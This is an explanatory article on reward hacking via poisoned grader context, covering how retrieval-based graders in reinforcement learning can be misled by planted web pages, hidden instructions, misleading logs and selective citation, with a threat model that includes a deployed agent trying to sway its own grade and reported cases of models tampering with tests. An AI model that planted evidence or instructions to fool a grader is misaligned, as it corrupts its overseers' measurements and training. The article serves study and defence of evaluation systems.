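# Reward hacking through poisoned context that the grader reads

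## What does it mean to poison what a grader reads?

A grader is a program, usually a language model, that scores or judges another model's work. Developers use graders to compare AI systems and to train them, because human readers are too slow and expensive for the volume of answers. Besides the answer itself, many graders read web search results, the sources an answer cites, or logs of what the system did. Poisoning what a grader reads means shaping that extra material in a way that makes the grader err. A company could do this to protect a product, and so could the model being graded. It can also happen unintentionally, as a by-product of training.

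### Training against a grader

In reinforcement learning, a model, called the policy, attempts a task many times, and the training program strengthens whatever earned a high score. A rollout is one complete attempt, including any searches and the final answer. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) describes a common version of the calculation. The policy produces a group of rollouts for each task, and the grader gives each one a reward. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation to get the rollout's advantage. Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, while a penalty keeps the policy from drifting too far from the model it started as. The truth of an answer affects this calculation only through the grade, so a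 wrong grade trains the policy as effectively as a right one.

Reward hacking is raising a score without doing better at what the developers wanted it to measure. This is possible because nearly every score is a proxy. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives the examples of user ratings, which stand in for helpful conversation, and unit tests, which stand in for working code. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) calls the difference between an output's true value and its computed score the proxy gap. On this account, reward hacking occurs when training shifts the policy toward outputs that score well but are in fact worse.

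Some of this looks deliberate. Rogero reports a finding by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.6 attempted to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of a coding test, using various elaborate methods to get at the grading criteria. But a model can also reward hack without planning to. Several ChatGPT versions developed a habit of mentioning goblins because, as OpenAI later explained, a reward model meant to encourage a "nerdy" persona gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned such creatures. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) argues more generally that a training process that merely keeps high-scoring outputs will concentrate on the grader's mistakes, even if nothing in the policy represents those mistakes. NIST, the US standards agency, counts a solution as cheating on an evaluation if it violates the evaluator's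 intent, whatever the model intended. This approach suits poisoned material because a policy can benefit from a false web page without holding any information about it.

### Graders that look things up

The simplest language-model grader gets a prompt containing the task, the answer and often a rubric, which is a list of criteria for checking the answer. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) defines such a judge as a function of the samples it evaluates and an "evaluation context". The paper's examples of context are instructions, criteria, worked demonstrations, prompt templates and interaction history. Most of these come from whoever runs the evaluation, and the list does not include retrieved web pages.

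A judge of this kind can rely only on its prompt and its training. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes two situations where these are not enough. A system may report that it repaired a file, and the judge has to inspect the file to confirm it. Or an answer may recommend a drug dosage, and the judge needs the current prescribing information to check it. Developers therefore build graders that collect evidence before reaching a verdict.

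Much of this collecting is retrieval. A search program selects the documents that best match a query, and the grader reads them. The documents may come from the open web, a company's archive or a store of saved pages. The program matches documents by relevance, so it can select a false document that is as relevant as a true one.

In symbols, the grade is

r = G(x, y, C), where C = R(q; W).

Here x is the task, y the answer and G the grader. C is the grader context, meaning everything the grader reads besides the task and the answer. R is the retrieval program, which runs the query q on the collection W. A rubric also belongs to C, though it usually reaches the grader without a search. Wang and colleagues write every evaluator as a function of x and y alone, which is enough for many graders. But a grader that searches can give the same answer to the same task different grades if someone changes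 W between gradings. The formula has at least one published counterpart, the verifier that Chen and colleagues use in training, which takes the prompt, the response and a set of retrieved passages as inputs.

The answer y, the query q and the collection W each offer a way to influence r. The answer is the most obvious route because the policy writes it. Many graders also build q from y, so the answer's wording helps determine which documents they retrieve, and citing a source points the grader to a specific place to look. Anyone who can add a document to W and get it to match the right queries also writes part of what the grader reads.

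These routes also work together. A planted page has no effect until a query retrieves it, and a policy whose phrasing happens to retrieve favourable pages benefits from a collection it never touched. You et al. model the evidence-gathering grader as a loop in which each check can depend on what earlier checks returned, which implies that a bad page read early may also steer later searches. The term "poisoned context" covers all of these cases. It means grader context that a person or an optimization process has shaped so that the grader errs.

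### An invented example: the kettle recall

Suppose a manufacturer recalled an electric kettle in March because the handle can come loose, and the recall is still in force. The task x is to say whether the kettle is under recall, and the policy produces four rollouts. Three correctly answer that it is. The fourth falsely answers that the manufacturer withdrew the recall in April.

The grader uses each answer's main claim as its query and reads the two best matches. It gives 1 if those pages together support the claim and 0 if they do not. At first the collection contains only the safety agency's notice from March and an old shop listing. The notice supports the three correct answers, and neither page supports the claimed withdrawal, so the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0. By the arithmetic above, each correct rollout has an advantage of about +0.58 and the false one has about −1.73.

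Now someone adds a page styled as a consumer news site and dated May, which reports that the agency retested the kettle and cancelled the recall. The page matches all four queries because they all concern the kettle's recall. The grader reads the March notice and the May report, and reasonably treats the newer page as overriding the older one. The false answer now gets 1 and the three correct ones get 0. The false rollout's advantage goes from −1.73 to +1.73, so the training program pushes the policy toward the false answer and away from the true one.

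The four answers and the grader are identical in both cases, and only W has changed. Whoever wrote the page may have wanted to sell leftover kettles and may never have heard of the training run. If the developers had a known correct answer to the question, they could have protected themselves with an outcome gate, a rule that gives other rewards only when the final answer matches the known one. But developers often use a searching grader because they have no such answer.

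### Planted instructions and planted evidence

The May page contains a false report, and the grader draws its own inference from it. The page is therefore planted evidence, which is text in the grader context that states or implies something false but contains no instructions. The same person could instead have hidden a line in the page telling any AI system that reads it to pass the answer. Such a line is a planted instruction, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection.

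*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, illustrates the planted instruction with a grading task. A recruiter uses a language model to score CVs against a job's requirements, and one candidate has hidden text in the CV that tells the model to approve it. This can work because the model receives the developer's instructions and the CV as one run of text and predicts what comes next. A database can keep commands apart from data, so a well-built one never executes a customer's name as a command. Developers can train a language model to give their own instructions priority, but David C argues that the underlying technology still doesn't distinguish instructions from data, and that the weakness may never go away completely.

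*Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) uses two airline advertisements to distinguish instructions from evidence. Both offer tickets for £100. One adds a planted instruction to ignore competitors even if they are cheaper, and the other adds a promise to refund 90% of the price after three days. A shopping program that relies on the promise is only comparing prices, not following a planted instruction, but it still loses its user's money if the promise is a lie. Schlichtkrull counts omitted details and one-sided presentation among the same attacks, so the text need not contain any false sentences.

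The distinction between planted commands and planted false statements matters most for detection. Software can look for the recognisable form of a command, but a plain false statement has no such form. *Utility Under Attack* (2026), which covers false entries planted in the memory of AI agents, notes that a scanner would have to know the answer already to catch the falsehood, and then nobody would need the stored text. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes a small model trained to spot instructions that conflict with a user's question. On passages that simply assert wrong facts, such as the wrong number of episodes in a television season, its detection rate was 14.3% before that training and 0.7% after. The low rate is unsurprising because the model was not trained to check facts, but it means that a good score against planted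 instructions is not evidence that a detector will catch planted falsehoods.

Schlichtkrull's remedy is to check a suspicious claim against other sources. A grader that searches already does this, but the sources it finds are of the same kind as the one that made the claim, so they may be poisoned too.

It can be hard to tell a factual claim from an instruction. For example, an attacker might write on a page that an official body accepts a certain answer as correct. This is phrased as a fact, but a grader may treat it as an order to accept that answer. For both kinds of attack, researchers usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produce the verdict the attacker wanted.

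### Three other problems

A grader can also go wrong in ways that have nothing to do with the material it looks up, and the remedies differ.

One is persuasion inside the answer itself. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) added persuasive language to mathematical solutions, using seven techniques based on Aristotle's appeals to logic, emotion and credibility. All 14 language-model judges tested were susceptible and frequently gave inflated scores to incorrect solutions. The influence is in the answer, y, so a developer who suspects it can see the whole attack there. The kettle answer, by contrast, looks the same whether or not someone has poisoned the web page its grader reads.

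Tampering with the grader's code changes G. NIST cites METR's observation of models that modified the tests or the scoring code during evaluations of their software skills. Wang and colleagues group this with interference with logs and other observation channels, since in each case the policy alters the evaluation's surroundings. This section separates the two. A policy that rewrites the scoring program has replaced the grader, while one that leaves misleading lines in a log the grader later reads has poisoned the grader's context and left the grader intact. Write protection on the scoring program prevents the rewriting but not the misleading log lines.

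Corrupting the grader's training data also changes G, but earlier and more lastingly. *ToxicRAG* (2026) draws the same contrast for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents: poisoned training data alters the model's learned parameters, while a poisoned document collection can change the output without retraining. Deleting the false kettle page would fix the next grade, but a grader that had learned from corrupted examples would keep making mistakes whatever it retrieved.

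### Where the idea came from

Search engines faced this problem before graders did. A high place in search results is worth money, so site owners had reason to make pages that would rank higher than they deserved. Pages and links made to do this are called web spam. In 2000 Andrei Broder, then chief scientist at the search engine AltaVista, gave the name adversarial information retrieval to the study of search and ranking when someone has made part of the collection to deceive the system. The *SIGIR Workshop Report* (2007) describes the relation between search engines and content providers as adversarial, because search engines aim to return accurate results and many providers will do whatever it takes to rank highly. A grader that searches is now in much the same position as the ranking program was, because it has to judge by documents written by people with a stake in the outcome.

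The worry about the model under test came later. A 2023 paper on model-graded evaluations, in which one language model scores another, examined what happens when an answer contains a message to its evaluator. In one example, the tested model has to say how it would escape from a dungeon and replies that it would fool the guard with a story. The evaluator has to rate how deceptive the reply is, from one to five, and the reply includes an injected request for a low rating. The researchers worried that more capable models might add such injections on their own. Their injected request was inside the answer, where anyone reading the transcript could find it. When the grader also reads web pages, cited sources and logs, a similar request can reach it from outside the answer.

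## How does outside text get into a grade?

In working systems, several programs work in stages to assemble the grader context C in the formula r = G(x, y, C), and each stage affects whose words the grader reads. Several research groups have published enough detail about their training systems to trace this text from its source to the score. Their papers do not test pages planted to fool the grader, so we can only infer the effects of such pages from the designs.

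### Pages that the policy cites

A deep search agent is a language model that answers hard questions by searching the web over many steps. Developers usually train one on questions with short known answers and reward it only for getting the answer right. *Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent can earn this reward without working out every step. One of the paper's training questions asks which body took over a scenic road in the early 1970s. The question identifies the road only through a chain of clues, from a charity to a hospital, a city built of stone and a bus depot. An agent trained on the final answer alone found the road and named the right body. It never worked out the charity or the hospital, and it guessed in its notes that the city was Ottawa, when it was Kingston.

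The group's remedy, Citation-aware Rubric Rewards (CaRR), gives extra reward for working out the whole chain. Before training, a language model splits each question into single factual statements, with placeholders for the unknown names. These statements are the rubric's criteria and stay fixed throughout training. The model that writes them sees only the question, so no web text enters at this stage. After each rollout, the grader and ordinary code run three checks.

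The first check uses only the final response. The grader records which name the response gives for each placeholder, and a criterion fails if any of its names is missing. The names do not have to match the ones used to build the question.

Web text enters at the second check. A program extracts the addresses that the response cites and collects everything the policy received from those addresses during the rollout. This includes search snippets, the text of opened pages (the tool returns the first 10,000 characters) and passages found by keyword. The grader then decides whether the collected text fully supports each criterion, with the policy's names filled in.

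The third check is a program that links each supported criterion to the names it contains and discards any criterion that shared names don't connect to the final answer. It adds no new text. When Zhang and colleagues removed this check, agents learned to satisfy isolated criteria with things unrelated to the answer.

The policy influences what the grader reads by writing the queries, opening the pages and choosing the citations. If it opens a page that contradicts its answer but doesn't cite that page, the contradiction never reaches the grader.

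An outsider has to get a page into the search results and have the policy cite it. Getting cited is not always hard. In a published example from testing, the trained agent supported its account of a Soviet spy couple with a history magazine, Wikipedia, a wiki on the fan site Fandom and a personal blog, among other sources.

The program collects text from at most 20 cited addresses. Zhang and colleagues set this limit to stop the agent from gaining reward by citing large numbers of pages, since more text gives the grader more chances to find support. The limit does not stop the agent from citing a single bad page. On a set of test questions that all the compared agents could finish, the agent trained with CaRR cited an average of 4.3 pages per answer.

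Zhang and colleagues compared the grader's decisions with human ones on 164 criteria from ten rollouts and found 95.1% agreement on whether the cited text supported the criterion. *EG-GRPO* (2026), which describes another reward for search agents, reports 91.0% on 67 claims in a similar comparison. These figures measure whether the grader understands its sources, not whether the sources are true. More accurate reading therefore doesn't protect against a planted page that plainly states a falsehood. An accurate grader will find that the page supports the false claim, and a human who checks only for support will agree.

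### What a known answer protects

CaRR limits the damage through the way it combines its rewards:

R = (1 − a)R₀ + a·R₀·Rr, with a = 0.3.

R₀ is 1 if the final answer matches the known answer and 0 otherwise. Rr is the share of criteria that passed all three checks, divided by the highest share of any rollout in the group.

For example, two rollouts might both answer a question correctly, with one supporting three of its five criteria and the other supporting all five. The best share in the group is 1, so Rr is 0.6 for the first and 1 for the second. Their rewards are 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88 and 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.0. If both had given a wrong answer, both would have earned 0, however well their citations supported it, because the outcome gate multiplies both terms by R₀.

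Without the gate, the second term would be a·Rr, and a false answer backed by a planted page could earn the full rubric reward. Suppose four rollouts all give wrong answers, and one of them cites a planted page that supports every criterion while the other rollouts support none. That rollout earns 0.3 and the others earn 0. The training program divides by the group's standard deviation, which is also small here, so the advantage is +1.73, the same as the false kettle answer received for a full reward of 1. With the gate, all four rollouts earn 0 and the policy learns nothing from the group.

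Zhang and colleagues trained a small model this way, giving rubric rewards to every rollout but planting no pages. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find, it scored 13.3%, compared with 17.5% with the gate and 14.1% before any reinforcement learning. Training without the gate therefore made the model worse on BrowseComp, as it did on the three other benchmarks. Their explanation is that some wrong rollouts received positive advantages when a group contained few right ones. The gate is therefore useful even when nobody is trying to deceive the grader.

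Under CaRR, a rollout with the right answer can still gain up to 0.3 from pages that falsely support the intermediate steps, because CaRR doesn't compare the intermediate names with known ones. *STAMP* (2026) describes a stricter check that gives the verifier the correct intermediate names along with the cited pages. Planted support for a wrong answer can also shrink the bonus for right answers in CaRR, because the highest share in the group can belong to a wrong rollout. This side effect is small and cannot push a right answer below 0.7 or lift a wrong one above 0.

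The greater limitation is that a gate only works when the answer is known. CaRR relies on artificial questions with short answers, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their way of writing criteria may not carry over directly to open-ended questions.

### Criteria written from search results

A long research report has no single correct answer to match. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, trained a model to write such reports using rubrics that change during training. The paper first appeared in 2025, and the ICML machine-learning conference published it in 2026. Its main grader never reads a web page. It sees the question, the final answer and one criterion at a time. Web text reaches the score through the criteria, in the following steps:

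1. Before training, a program searches for each question and passes the top ten results to a language model. The model writes a first set of criteria, which remain in use throughout.
2. At each training step, the policy produces eight rollouts per question, searching as it goes.
3. A rubric-writing model reads the question, the existing criteria and all eight rollouts, including the text that their searches returned. It writes new criteria. Positive ones reward strengths or newly found knowledge, and negative ones penalise faults.
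4. The grader scores each final answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on every criterion. The rubric reward is the weighted sum of these scores, divided by the total weight of the positive criteria.
5. The program drops any changing criterion on which all eight answers scored the same. It ranks the others by the standard deviation of their scores and keeps at most five.

About 4,000 of the roughly 9,000 training questions came with criteria from an existing dataset, which replaced the first step for those questions.

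Outside text enters at the first step, from any page that ranks well in a search for the question. The rubric-writing model is instructed to use only the supplied snippets as evidence and to tie its detailed requirements to particular snippets. Suppose the task is a report on the recalled kettle, and the ten results include the page that falsely says the recall was cancelled in May. The model might then write the criterion "states that the agency cancelled the recall in May". If the rubric has four other criteria of equal weight, a truthful report that meets those four would score 0.8, while an equally good report that repeats the falsehood would score 1.0.

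This is planted evidence that has become part of the marking scheme, which makes it hard for the grader to catch. The grader doesn't see the page behind the criterion, and it is told to "Judge only the specified aspect(s)" of the answer. Even if the grader had information about the recall, it would be following its instructions if it rewarded the false report.

The third step gives each rollout some influence over how the others are scored. If one rollout retrieves a false page, the rubric-writing model may treat the page's claim as new knowledge and turn it into a criterion for all eight. The fifth step could then help keep that criterion, because it favors criteria on which the answers differ and has no separate test for truth. A false statement that half the answers contain separates them very well, while a true statement that all of them contain gets dropped.

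However, Shao and colleagues had the rubric-writing model read all eight rollouts together so that it would have more information than any single rollout had and could check facts better. A model that compares eight sets of search results may notice that one page conflicts with the rest. It is an open question which effect would be stronger if the results included a planted page.

A version of GPT-4o with web search checked whether the criteria were true. It first separated criteria that assert a fact from those that only ask the answer to cover a topic, then looked up the asserted facts. The rubrics scored between 0.94 and 1.00 for factuality, so this method seems to produce few false criteria on the ordinary web. The scores are weaker evidence about a poisoned web, because the checking model also relied on search results and was instructed not to lower the score for a claim it could not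 verify. A false criterion therefore counted against the rubric only if the search turned up evidence that it was false.

Developers also have a good reason to accept the risk, because search improves the rubrics. In one comparison, Shao and colleagues trained the same starting model for 500 steps with different fixed rubrics. Its average score over four benchmarks fell by 1.1 points with one general rubric, rose by 0.2 with criteria a model wrote from memory, and rose by 1.7 with criteria written from search results. In a second comparison, over 650 steps, the score rose by 3.1 points with search-based criteria alone and by 4.0 with evolving criteria added.

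The negative criteria are meant to catch reward hacking as it appears. The main example is an answer that copies retrieved text word for word, because copied text is sure to agree with its citation. Another example comes from a model trained for a long time on a single request, a survey of research on retrieval, with a starting criterion that required only a mention of the field's first paper. One of its outputs was a block of Python code that supposedly created the survey. Both faults are visible in the answer, so a model that reads the rollouts can describe and penalise them. A false claim taken from a web page is harder to penalise this way because it looks like the result of good research.

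In DR Tulu, web text also had a more direct route into the grade, through a separate reward for citations. A grader split each answer into claims and read the snippets cited for each one. It gave full, half or no credit for support and also checked relevance. DR Tulu dropped this reward after 650 of 1,900 training steps because it had stopped improving and was slowing training. Until then, a snippet that supported a claim could raise the score even if the claim was false.

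*DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) kept the rubrics but took the live web out of training. Its program breaks a topic into smaller questions and retrieves documents for each one from local copies of Wikipedia and OpenScholar, a collection of scientific papers. A language model writes the training question and its criteria from those documents, and a second model checks that the evidence supports them. The model being trained searches the same local copies.

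This arrangement avoids calls to outside search services and prevents anyone from influencing the rewards by publishing a page after the copies were made. Any false article already in the copies is still a problem, perhaps a worse one, because the question, the criteria and the policy's own searches may all draw on it. The loss in quality was small. The model performed about as well as DR Tulu with roughly a thirteenth of the computing time for reinforcement learning, and it still worked in tests with live web search.

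### Documents retrieved to check facts

Other rewards check the answer's facts directly. Chen and colleagues choose the passages for their verifier in two stages. Before training, a program searches Google with a reference response for each prompt and saves up to ten of the resulting pages. During training, the policy's own response is the query that selects eight passages from those pages. The verifier looks only for contradictions, and the reward is 0 if it finds any and 1 if it finds none.

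The method reduced the share of false claims in long answers by 39.3%. On short questions, it reduced the share of wrong answers from 60.6% to 27.6%, mainly because the model learned to reply "I don't know" when it lacked the knowledge.

Saving the pages in advance limits how outside text can reach the verifier. The policy cannot add a page, though its wording affects which passages the verifier reads. An outsider's page has to rank in the search before the program saves the results. The reference response helps to choose the pages but is not used in grading, so it is not an outcome gate. It may also be wrong. The prompts come from WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and OpenAI's models, so the reference is apparently another model's answer.

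The rule about contradictions makes it easier to penalize a true answer than to get a false one rewarded. A single planted passage that contradicts a true answer is enough to reduce its reward to 0. For a false answer to be rewarded, the passages that contradict it have to be missing from the eight passages the verifier reads. If true and false passages both reach the verifier and it applies the rule strictly, both answers earn 0, and only a response that avoids the point earns 1. This kind of poisoning would teach the policy to say "I don't know" about things it knows, which may be more useful for suppressing a fact than for spreading a falsehood.

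Chen and colleagues argue that an all-or-nothing reward resists hacking because a change of style cannot earn partial credit. This argument is sound for how the policy words its answers, but it doesn't extend to false documents. Their formal description assumes a store of "reliable documents", but the pages come from ordinary search results. The selection step they describe tests quantity, discarding a prompt if the search yields fewer than three pages.

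Checking everything in a long answer takes a lot of work, so Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, trained a second model, the critic, to choose what to check. The critic reads a biography and picks one fact that is likely to be wrong, and an external validator checks that fact against Wikipedia. If the fact fails the check, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the model that wrote the biography gets 0. If it passes, the rewards are reversed. For eight-sentence biographies by the larger of two models, factual precision reached 0.889 with about 77,000 checks, compared with 0.867 and about 439,000 checks for a method that checked every fact.

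The policy writes the claims here, but the critic decides which one the validator looks up. Training then depends on the validator's verdicts. When Wu and colleagues replaced those verdicts with random ones, precision ended at 0.607, slightly below the untrained model's 0.619, while a working validator brought the same model to 0.817. Random errors partly cancel out, but a false Wikipedia passage would produce the same error every time. The critic would earn a reward whenever it challenged the true fact that the passage contradicts, so it would learn to seek that fact out just as it seeks out real errors. The policy would learn to omit the fact or give the false version.

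### The whole pool of retrieved pages

CaRR's grader does not see pages that the policy read but did not cite. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a grader that reads all the retrieved documents along with the question and the answer. It runs up to six checks, stopping at the first failure. The early checks test whether the answer cites a relevant document, whether at least two cited sources support the main claim, and whether those sources have independent origins. The later ones test whether the answer acknowledges conflicting documents, describes the evidence fairly, and weighs the sources by authority, date and consistency. The result is a label from 1 to 7, which is converted to a reward of (label − 1) / 6.

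This closes the gap that selective citing leaves in CaRR, because a policy that ignores a contradicting page now fails the fourth check. The search results were also frozen while a policy was trained with this reward, so it could choose which results to cite but not which results were available. After 200 training steps, the average label from a separate judge had risen from 2.83 to 4.19.

However, the training has no outcome gate. It uses no known answer and no separate reward for truth, in order to test the grounding reward alone. The paper describes this reward as a measure of how well sources support an answer, to be used in addition to checking the answer. Used alone, it could give a high reward to a false answer supported by two planted pages that appear to have separate origins. In the kettle case, the last check might even favor the false answer, because the false page is newer than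 the true notice and a grader that weighs dates could prefer it.

The independence check addresses a problem that occurs even without an attacker. Zhao and colleagues examined 256 rollouts from Tencent's search assistant Yuanbao that had passed the service's own check of the final answer. In 85 of them (33.2%), the supporting citations did not have independent origins. In another 32, the assistant overlooked a conflict between sources. A grader that only counts supporting pages would have credited the 85 with corroboration they lacked. An attacker could exploit the same mistake by copying one false page to several sites.

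### Entry points compared

The table covers the rewards whose published designs make clear how outside text gets into the grade. "Anyone" means anyone who can get a page into the relevant search results.

| Reward | Outside text behind the score | Who picks the text | Who can write it | Does a known answer limit the damage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRR, by Zhang and colleagues | Snippets and page text from up to 20 cited addresses | The policy, by searching, opening and citing | Anyone | Yes. A wrong final answer earns 0, and false support can add at most 0.3 to a right one |
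| First criteria in DR Tulu, by Shao and colleagues | Top ten search results for the question | The search engine | Anyone | No |
| Evolving criteria in DR Tulu | Search text and answers from eight rollouts | The policy, through its queries, and then the rubric-writing model | Anyone, and the policy through its answers | No |
| Citation reward in DR Tulu | Snippets cited for each claim | The policy | Anyone | No |
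| Rubrics by Zhu and colleagues | Documents in local copies of Wikipedia and OpenScholar | A search program and the model that writes the criteria | Contributors to those collections before the copies were made | No |
| Contradiction check by Chen and colleagues | Eight passages from up to ten saved pages | Google Search, then the wording of the policy's response | Anyone, until the program saves the pages | No. A reference response only helps to choose the pages |
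| Critic and validator by Wu and colleagues | Wikipedia text about one claim | The critic, by choosing the claim | Wikipedia's editors | No |
| Grounding reward by Zhao and colleagues | The whole pool of retrieved documents | The search that produced the frozen pool | Anyone, until the pool is frozen | No |

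## Who could plant the text, and what would it take?

A threat model describes who might attack a system, what each attacker wants and what each can do. For a grader that reads outside text, it has to cover four actors. A deployed agent that expects to be graded may try to fool the grader, and so may an outsider who wants to spread a claim. A policy in training and an ordinary web spammer can distort a grade without intending to.

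| Actor | Goal | What it can write | What it knows of the grader | Feedback it gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy in training | None needed | Answers, queries and citations; in some tasks also files and logs | Nothing, unless its instructions describe the grading | A reward for every rollout |
| Deployed agent that expects a grade | A good verdict on its own work | Its answer, files and logs; web pages if its tools allow posting | What the task discloses, plus guesses | Often none until the work is over |
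| Outsider | A model that learns or repeats a certain claim | Web pages, wiki articles, forum posts | Published designs and code | Search rankings; the model's behaviour only after release |
| Ordinary spammer | Visitors and sales | Web pages in bulk | Nothing | Search rankings and traffic |

### Why a policy needs no intention

A search policy usually cannot write to the web. Zhang and colleagues, for example, gave their agents tools that could only read pages. But the policy can still choose its queries and citations, and it gets far more feedback than anyone who might plant text. Zhang and colleagues used 2,234 questions, with eight rollouts per question and three passes through the set, so each training run involved about 53,600 graded attempts.

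The group-relative advantage turns those grades into habits. Suppose eight rollouts produce equally good reports, and seven of them score 0.5. The eighth happens to word a query in a way that brings up a page favourable to its answer. It cites the page and scores 1.0. The calculation runs as follows:

- Mean: (7 × 0.5 + 1.0) / 8 = 0.5625
- Standard deviation: √[(7 × 0.0625² + 0.4375²) / 8] ≈ 0.165
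- Advantage of the lucky rollout: (1.0 − 0.5625) / 0.165 ≈ +2.65
- Advantage of each of the others: (0.5 − 0.5625) / 0.165 ≈ −0.38

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that proposed this method, gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout the same advantage. Training therefore strengthens the lucky query, the decision to open the page, the citation and everything else in the rollout, whether or not the model intended any of it. Zhang and colleagues exclude the retrieved text from this credit, so their policy learns to find and cite pages but not to reproduce them.

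As with CaRR's reward without its gate, the size of the undeserved gain doesn't affect the advantages, so a score of 0.51 would produce the same ones as 1.0. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) prove in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* that no advantage in a group of G rollouts can exceed √(G − 1). The limit for eight rollouts is 2.65, and a single score above seven equal ones always reaches it.

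Li and colleagues also show that one extreme reward shrinks the differences in advantage among the remaining rollouts. For example, suppose three reports deserve a reward of 0.4, two deserve 0.5 and three deserve 0.6. The best reports then have an advantage 2.31 higher than the worst. If a favourable page raises one of the 0.5 reports to 1.0, that difference falls to 1.07. The policy learns to cite the page and learns less from the differences in quality among the other reports.

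Not every training program divides by the standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) compares the original method with two successors. One, Dr. GRPO, leaves out the division. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) criticises the division for giving questions unequal weight. Without it, the advantages in the first example would be +0.44 and −0.06, and a gain of 0.01 would count for a fiftieth as much as a gain of 0.5. Trivial gains therefore have less influence, but a false page that earns a large reward still gets a large advantage. The other, DAPO, discards groups in which all rewards are equal, so it would keep the group in the first example.

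One lucky result doesn't create a habit, since the next group may push the policy another way. A habit forms when the same kind of page repeatedly earns undeserved credit. As the habit spreads, rollouts that lack it are penalised more heavily. When seven of the eight rollouts cite the favourable page, each of the seven gets an advantage of only +0.38, while the one that doesn't cite it gets −2.65. When all eight cite it and score the same, every advantage is zero, so that group neither strengthens nor weakens the habit.

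A developer would not notice any of this from the rewards alone. *SOAR* (2026) similarly points out that when a search agent's reward depends only on its answer, the reward does not show whether the answer came from retrieved evidence or from the model's own memory.

### An agent that expects a grade

After deployment, an agent's scores usually no longer change its weights, so an agent that plants text either learned the habit in training or works out during the task that a grader will read its output and what might sway that grader. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) describes a similar attacker, the content author, who is authorised to submit work and hides the manipulation in it, such as in exam answers or comments in source code. Digital signatures and encrypted connections don't prevent this, because the text comes from the person entitled to send it. They also don't help with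 a log that an agent is supposed to write and a grader is supposed to read.

Agents that work on software can write to more places than search agents can, both in training and in use, but developers can restrict what reaches the grader. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes testing each submitted code change in a separate environment, which excluded anything else the model had altered on its own machine. A second model then read the code that passed, looking for signs of reward hacking, so this judge still read text written by the policy.

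Separation depends on the environment having no exploitable flaws. In an early version of one task in *Incident-Arena* (2026), a flaw let an agent run code on the grader's machine. An agent with that access could replace the grader as well as poison what it reads.

Without such a flaw, the deployed agent's main handicap is that it may get only one attempt and never learn why it passed or failed. It may also run out of time. An agent that can post to the web could publish a page supporting its answer, but a grader that uses a search engine won't find the page until the engine has crawled and indexed it, and the task may be over by then. If the grader instead opens the addresses an answer cites, the page can influence it as soon as it is online.

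### An outsider with something to spread

Unlike the policy in training, the outsider can write whatever he likes on the web but sees almost nothing of the grading. Before the developers stop collecting pages, his page has to get into the search index and rank for queries he can only guess at. He can check its ranking, but he can't learn whether the page changed a model until the developers release that model.

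Published research saves an attacker some guesswork. Zhang and colleagues released their code and data, as is normal in the field, so anyone can study the questions and how the grader treats citations. Web space can also be cheap. *BadJudge* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that attackers can buy expired domains whose addresses appear in published datasets, which lets them control what the next download from those addresses contains.

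An outsider can publish a false page, but an agent may never see it. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026) models the outsider as someone who adds a fixed number of pages to an otherwise clean web, and it separately records which of those pages each agent saw. An attack can fail because the model resisted the false page or because the search never returned it, and only the first kind of failure is evidence that the model can resist poisoned pages.

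Security researchers have generally assumed that outsiders can tamper with only the first stage of training. According to *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), anyone can place text on the web for a developer to collect for pretraining, but poisoning the later stages requires access that ordinary web users lack. A grader that searches the live web weakens this assumption. Its verdicts set the rewards in reinforcement learning, a later stage, so a web page can influence the policy's weights without entering a training dataset. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports another way to poison a later stage, in which a planted instruction misleads a "teacher" agent while developers record its work. A student model trained on the recordings then learns the corrupted behaviour.

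Al Masoud and colleagues follow the usual classification, which separates attacks on a judge's training from attacks on a finished judge in use. A false page that fools a finished grader is the second kind, but if the grader is producing rewards, the same page is also an attack on the policy's training.

The strongest limit on an outsider is a closed collection, like the local copies that Zhu and colleagues used. *EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) notes that Search-R1 and several related search agents were also trained on a fixed copy of Wikipedia. Scale is another limit, since any one question accounted for only 24 of the 53,600 rollouts in the training by Zhang and colleagues. A page about one kettle might teach a policy a falsehood about that kettle, but teaching it a general habit would take many pages with something in common.

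### Spammers who have never heard of the grader

Ordinary spammers already produce pages like that, on thousands of subjects and in a similar style, and tune them to rank well in search. In 2025 the software developer Simon Willison quoted Anthropic's account of building a multi-agent research system. Human testers had noticed that the early agents consistently chose content farms, sites that mass-produce articles to attract search traffic, over more authoritative sources such as academic papers. Anthropic added guidance on source quality to the agents' instructions, which helped.

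Those agents were gathering material for reports, not grading them. But a policy with the same preference would cite the same pages, and a grader that reads cited pages would then read them too. The spammer isn't trying to influence any particular grade. Most of his pages have no bearing on a given question, and some are accurate. But if such pages state answers more plainly than careful sources do, a grader that looks for clear support will keep rewarding the policy for citing them.

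### An outsider and a training program together

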